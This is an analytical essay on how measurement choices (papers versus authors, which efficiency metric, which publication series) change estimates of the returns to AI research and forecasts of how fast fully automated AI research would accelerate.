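Suppose, for illustration, that a field's software efficiency grows by 60% a year, its annual number of papers by 40% and its number of authors by 30%, all compounded continuously. In one year, efficiency rises 1.82-fold, papers 1.49-fold and authors 1.35-fold.

An analyst estimates r by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. The same field can give five different answers:

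| Output | Input | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Papers | 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Software efficiency | Authors | 0.60 / 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Papers | Authors | 0.40 / 0.30 | 1.33 |
| Papers | Papers | 0.40 / 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Software efficiency | All labour and computing | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.86 |

The last row includes researchers who don't publish and the computing used for experiments. If total labour grows by 50% a year and computing by 80%, Ho and Whitfill's weights of one-third for labour and two-thirds for computing give a combined growth rate of 70%. The resulting estimate is the only one below 1, where fully automated research would slow down instead of speeding up. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for language models differ in the same way, at about 1.9 with papers as the input and 0.96 with OpenAI's staff and computing.

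An analyst can accidentally use paper counts to measure both input and output. For example, they might measure output in papers and, lacking employment data, estimate the research workforce by assuming that each paper takes two person-years. The input is then twice the paper count, so r is 1 whatever happened in the field. In Douglas and Verstyuk's model, predicted output also always grows exactly as fast as the combined input, because the exponents on computing and labour add up to 1 and the productivity term has no trend. The model can fit the data badly, but it can't be used to detect diminishing returns.

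Dividing growth rates is a shortcut for estimating r that sometimes works well. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, while a full statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues gave 0.25. They also show that if λ is large, the shortcut is accurate for any input that keeps rising, even at an uneven rate. It can fail when λ is small, as it did for the chess program Stockfish.

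### Correcting for papers per unit of effort

The number of papers equals total effort multiplied by papers per unit of effort, so the growth rates of these two factors add up to the growth rate of papers. If papers per unit of effort grow at a rate q, effort grows at the rate of papers minus q, and

true r = output growth / (paper growth − q)

In the illustrative field, q is 0.10 if the number of authors is the right measure of effort, and the formula gives 0.60 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 2.0. If effort really grows by 70% a year, q is −0.30 and the formula gives 0.86.

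Salami slicing and faster writing with AI make q positive, so using a paper count as the input makes the estimate of r too low. Secrecy, larger experiments and more demanding projects make q negative, so the estimate is too high. These influences can cancel out, and an analyst needs only their sum. An analyst confident that q lies between −0.20 and 0.10 can conclude that r lies between 1.0 and 2.0.

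The true r is 1 when q equals paper growth minus output growth, which here is −0.20. Papers per unit of effort would then halve every three and a half years. Changes in papers per author are much smaller. Li and colleagues found a decline of 0.8% a year in AI, which would lower r only from 1.50 to 1.47, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) finds that papers per author on arXiv stayed fairly flat when authors share the credit for each paper.

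Computing could easily have such a large effect. Suppose papers track labour perfectly and computing for research grows fourfold a year, as it has for training notable models. If computing has a weight of only 0.2, the low figure that Douglas and Verstyuk use, total effort grows by 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1.39, or about 0.60 a year. Efficiency grows at the same rate, so r is 1. The treatment of computing therefore matters much more than the choice between papers and authors.

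### When each author writes more papers

When papers per author rise, research looks harder if paper counts are used to measure input, and easier if they are used to measure output. The next table holds efficiency growth at 60% a year and growth in the number of authors at 30%, and changes only how many papers each author writes.

| Growth of papers per author | Growth of papers | r with papers as input to efficiency | r with papers as output of authors |
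|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 20% | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 0% | 30% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.20 | 1.67 |

A faster-growing paper count suggests that the same gains in efficiency took more effort if papers are the input, or that each author discovered more if papers are the output. In every row, the two estimates multiply to 2.0, the r for efficiency with authors as the input, because the growth rate of papers cancels out. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether returns to research are falling even if they use the same figures for papers, authors and efficiency.

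The right estimate depends on why papers per author rose. The table below gives three explanations for the 10% row. It assumes that work per author and new knowledge per paper stay constant, apart from the change named in each row.

| Reason for the rise | True growth of effort | True growth of ideas | r for efficiency | r for ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors do more research | 40% | 40% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
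| The same work yields more ideas | 30% | 40% | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Authors put less into each paper | 30% | 30% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The paper count is the right measure of input if authors do more research, and of output if the same work yields more ideas. If authors put less into each paper, the count is wrong for both, and the number of authors is a better measure of input. Scher, who commented on Harrison's post, suspected something like this last case.

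Papers can also be a middle step between researchers' work and better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model of this kind to illustrate fully automated research. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers take one researcher two months and double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half, but slows down if it takes six, which they finish in three months.

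Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as many papers as the one before. When r is 1, the number of papers needed doubles each time. A rise from two papers to three gives an r of 1.7, while a rise from two to six gives an r of 0.63.

The toy model assumes that every paper takes the same amount of work. Suppose that after the first doubling, the researchers put a quarter less work into each paper. The second doubling now takes four papers instead of three, but still takes only a month and a half. An analyst who counted only papers would see the number required double from two to four and conclude that r is 1, although progress is accelerating exactly as before.

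### The unit of output

In the illustrative field, with authors as the input, r is 1.33 for papers and 2.0 for software efficiency. Efficiency has the higher r because it rises with the 1.5th power of the number of papers, and so grows 1.5 times as fast. The difference does not show that research is better at producing efficiency than papers.

The same thing happens whenever an analyst replaces a measure of output with a power of it. If B = A^k, B grows k times as fast as A. In the idea production function, λ stays the same, β is divided by k and r is multiplied by k. Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark index doubles three or four times as often as their paper count, so for any given input, the r estimated from the index would be three or four times as high.

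Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of output that eventually grows exponentially when input does, because the idea production function suits such measures. This argues against using a chess program's rating directly, since the rating rises linearly when efficiency grows exponentially. But the rule doesn't help in choosing between efficiency and its square, because both grow exponentially.

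Forecasts about automated research need to measure output on a scale where doubling it doubles the research workforce. If developers halve the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. The threshold of r = 1 therefore applies most directly to runtime efficiency, which is measured by the computing needed to run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the available estimates measure other things. The computer vision estimate uses the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate uses the amount of experience a program needs to learn.

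Better training efficiency lets developers train a more capable model with the same chips, but it is unclear how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the number of researchers, and call this assumption potentially questionable. If it were worth only 1.5 times as many researchers, we would have to multiply an r of 1.5 by log₂(1.5), or 0.58, before comparing it with 1, which would give 0.88. If it were worth three times as many, the result would be 2.4. Doubling efficiency could be worth more than doubling the number of researchers because, as they point out, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

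Nobody has such a conversion for papers. Doubling the number of published ideas might double automated researchers' productivity or barely change it, so an r of 1.33 for ideas is weak evidence about whether automated research would accelerate.

Even measurements of software efficiency differ. Forethought lists three for image recognition. The table divides the 13-month doubling time of the number of authors, from Erdil and colleagues, by the doubling time of each measure.

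| Measure of efficiency | Doubles every | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training, according to Epoch AI | 9 months | 1.44 |
| Training, according to OpenAI | 16 months | 0.81 |
| Runtime, according to OpenAI | 15 months | 0.87 |

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures end in 2017 and 2019, while the author count runs to 2022. But changing only the output measure can move the estimate for vision from well above 1 to below 1.

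All of these measures also leave out some progress. Forethought suggests that improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and prompts, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. Its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of computing power stays fixed. These adjustments rest more on judgement than on measurement, but they are as large as most of the differences between paper counts and author counts.

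### The choice of publication series

An analyst who counts papers still has to choose which series to use. Karl and colleagues quote two that seem to describe the same field. In one, the number of AI publications more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000. In the other, the monthly number of papers doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 in 2023. At that rate, the monthly number would grow 53-fold in 11 years, the length of time from 2010 to 2021.

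The next table shows what r would be if each of four series were the input and software efficiency grew by 60% a year.

| Series | Doubles every | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in deep learning for vision (Erdil and colleagues) | 13 months | 64% | 0.94 |
| Monthly AI papers (quoted by Karl and colleagues) | 23 months | 36% | 1.7 |
| AI papers on arXiv (Li and colleagues) | 29 months | 29% | 2.1 |
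| AI papers in Web of Science (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 10 years | 7% | 8.7 |

The highest r is about nine times the lowest. By comparison, Li and colleagues' counts of arXiv papers and authors would give values of r that differ by only about 2%.

Much of the difference comes from how broad each series is. At 4,000 papers a month, the narrower series has about 48,000 a year, a tenth of the broader count that Karl and colleagues quote. It also started from a lower base. The periods differ too. Douglas and Verstyuk's series covers about five decades, including many years before the deep learning boom.

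A slow-growing series is not necessarily wrong, since efficiency gains may draw on work from across AI. But the r of 8.7 is hard to believe, because it combines rapid recent software progress with a growth rate that mostly reflects earlier decades.

Mixing data series distorts estimates of r more than choosing the wrong series does. An analyst who used Web of Science papers as the output and authors in deep learning for vision as the input would get an r of 0.11, as if research had almost stopped producing anything. Taking papers and authors from the same arXiv categories gives an r of 0.98.

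### From r to a forecast

Chan and colleagues base their forecast of tenfold faster progress on averages of Ho and Whitfill's exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. After full automation, the growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, of the time the previous one took.
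3. A tenfold growth rate requires log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result is very sensitive to how fast the input grows. If true effort grew 10% faster than the publication count, for example by 33% a year instead of 30%, then effort is proportional to the count raised to the power 1.1. To keep the same fit to past progress, we must divide λ by 1.1 and leave β at 1.01. The next table repeats the calculation for several sizes of this error, without rounding the number of doublings.

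| Growth of true effort, compared with the count | λ | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 1.56 | 1.54 | 69% | 13 months |
| The same | 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 10% faster | 1.27 | 1.26 | 83% | 24 months |
| 20% faster | 1.17 | 1.16 | 90% | 39 months |
| 30% faster | 1.08 | 1.07 | 95% | 7.4 years |
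| 40% faster | 1.00 | 0.99 | 101% | Never |

A new Bayesian fit would probably change both exponents. If λ stayed at 1.40 and β rose by 10% instead, the third row would show 22 months rather than 24. The 30% row is hardly a realistic forecast, because it requires about 50 doublings, a roughly quadrillion-fold gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches physical limits.

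Errors of 10% or 20% are easy to make. Chan and colleagues caution that the number of unique authors is an imperfect proxy for research labour and could bias r in either direction, partly because analysts may define a field too narrowly or too broadly.

For example, suppose that a count growing by 30% a year covers 70% of the useful research, and a neighbouring field supplies the rest. If effort in the neighbouring field grew by 50% a year, total effort grew by 36% a year, a rate 20% higher than the count's. Progress would then take 39 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17. If effort in the neighbouring field grew by only 20% a year, total effort grew by 27%, and the time would fall to 13 months.

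Even with a perfect count of effort, the timing would remain uncertain, because steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β, and the speed of the acceleration depends on their difference. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1 and β is 0.72, the 17 months become 23. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.43, they become 37. Lower values of λ may well be more realistic, since Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic.

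The starting pace matters too. Chan and colleagues take the 4.5-month doubling time from recent estimates of training efficiency, but the exponents come from studies that assumed slower progress. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, a threefold gain each year, means a doubling every 7.5 months. From that starting pace, it would take about 29 months for progress to become ten times faster. But if software had been improving at the faster pace all along, Ho and Whitfill's r for language models would also have been higher.

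The equation is also doubtful at such speeds. Economists have tested it mostly on growth of a few percent a year. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 19 months, only two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.
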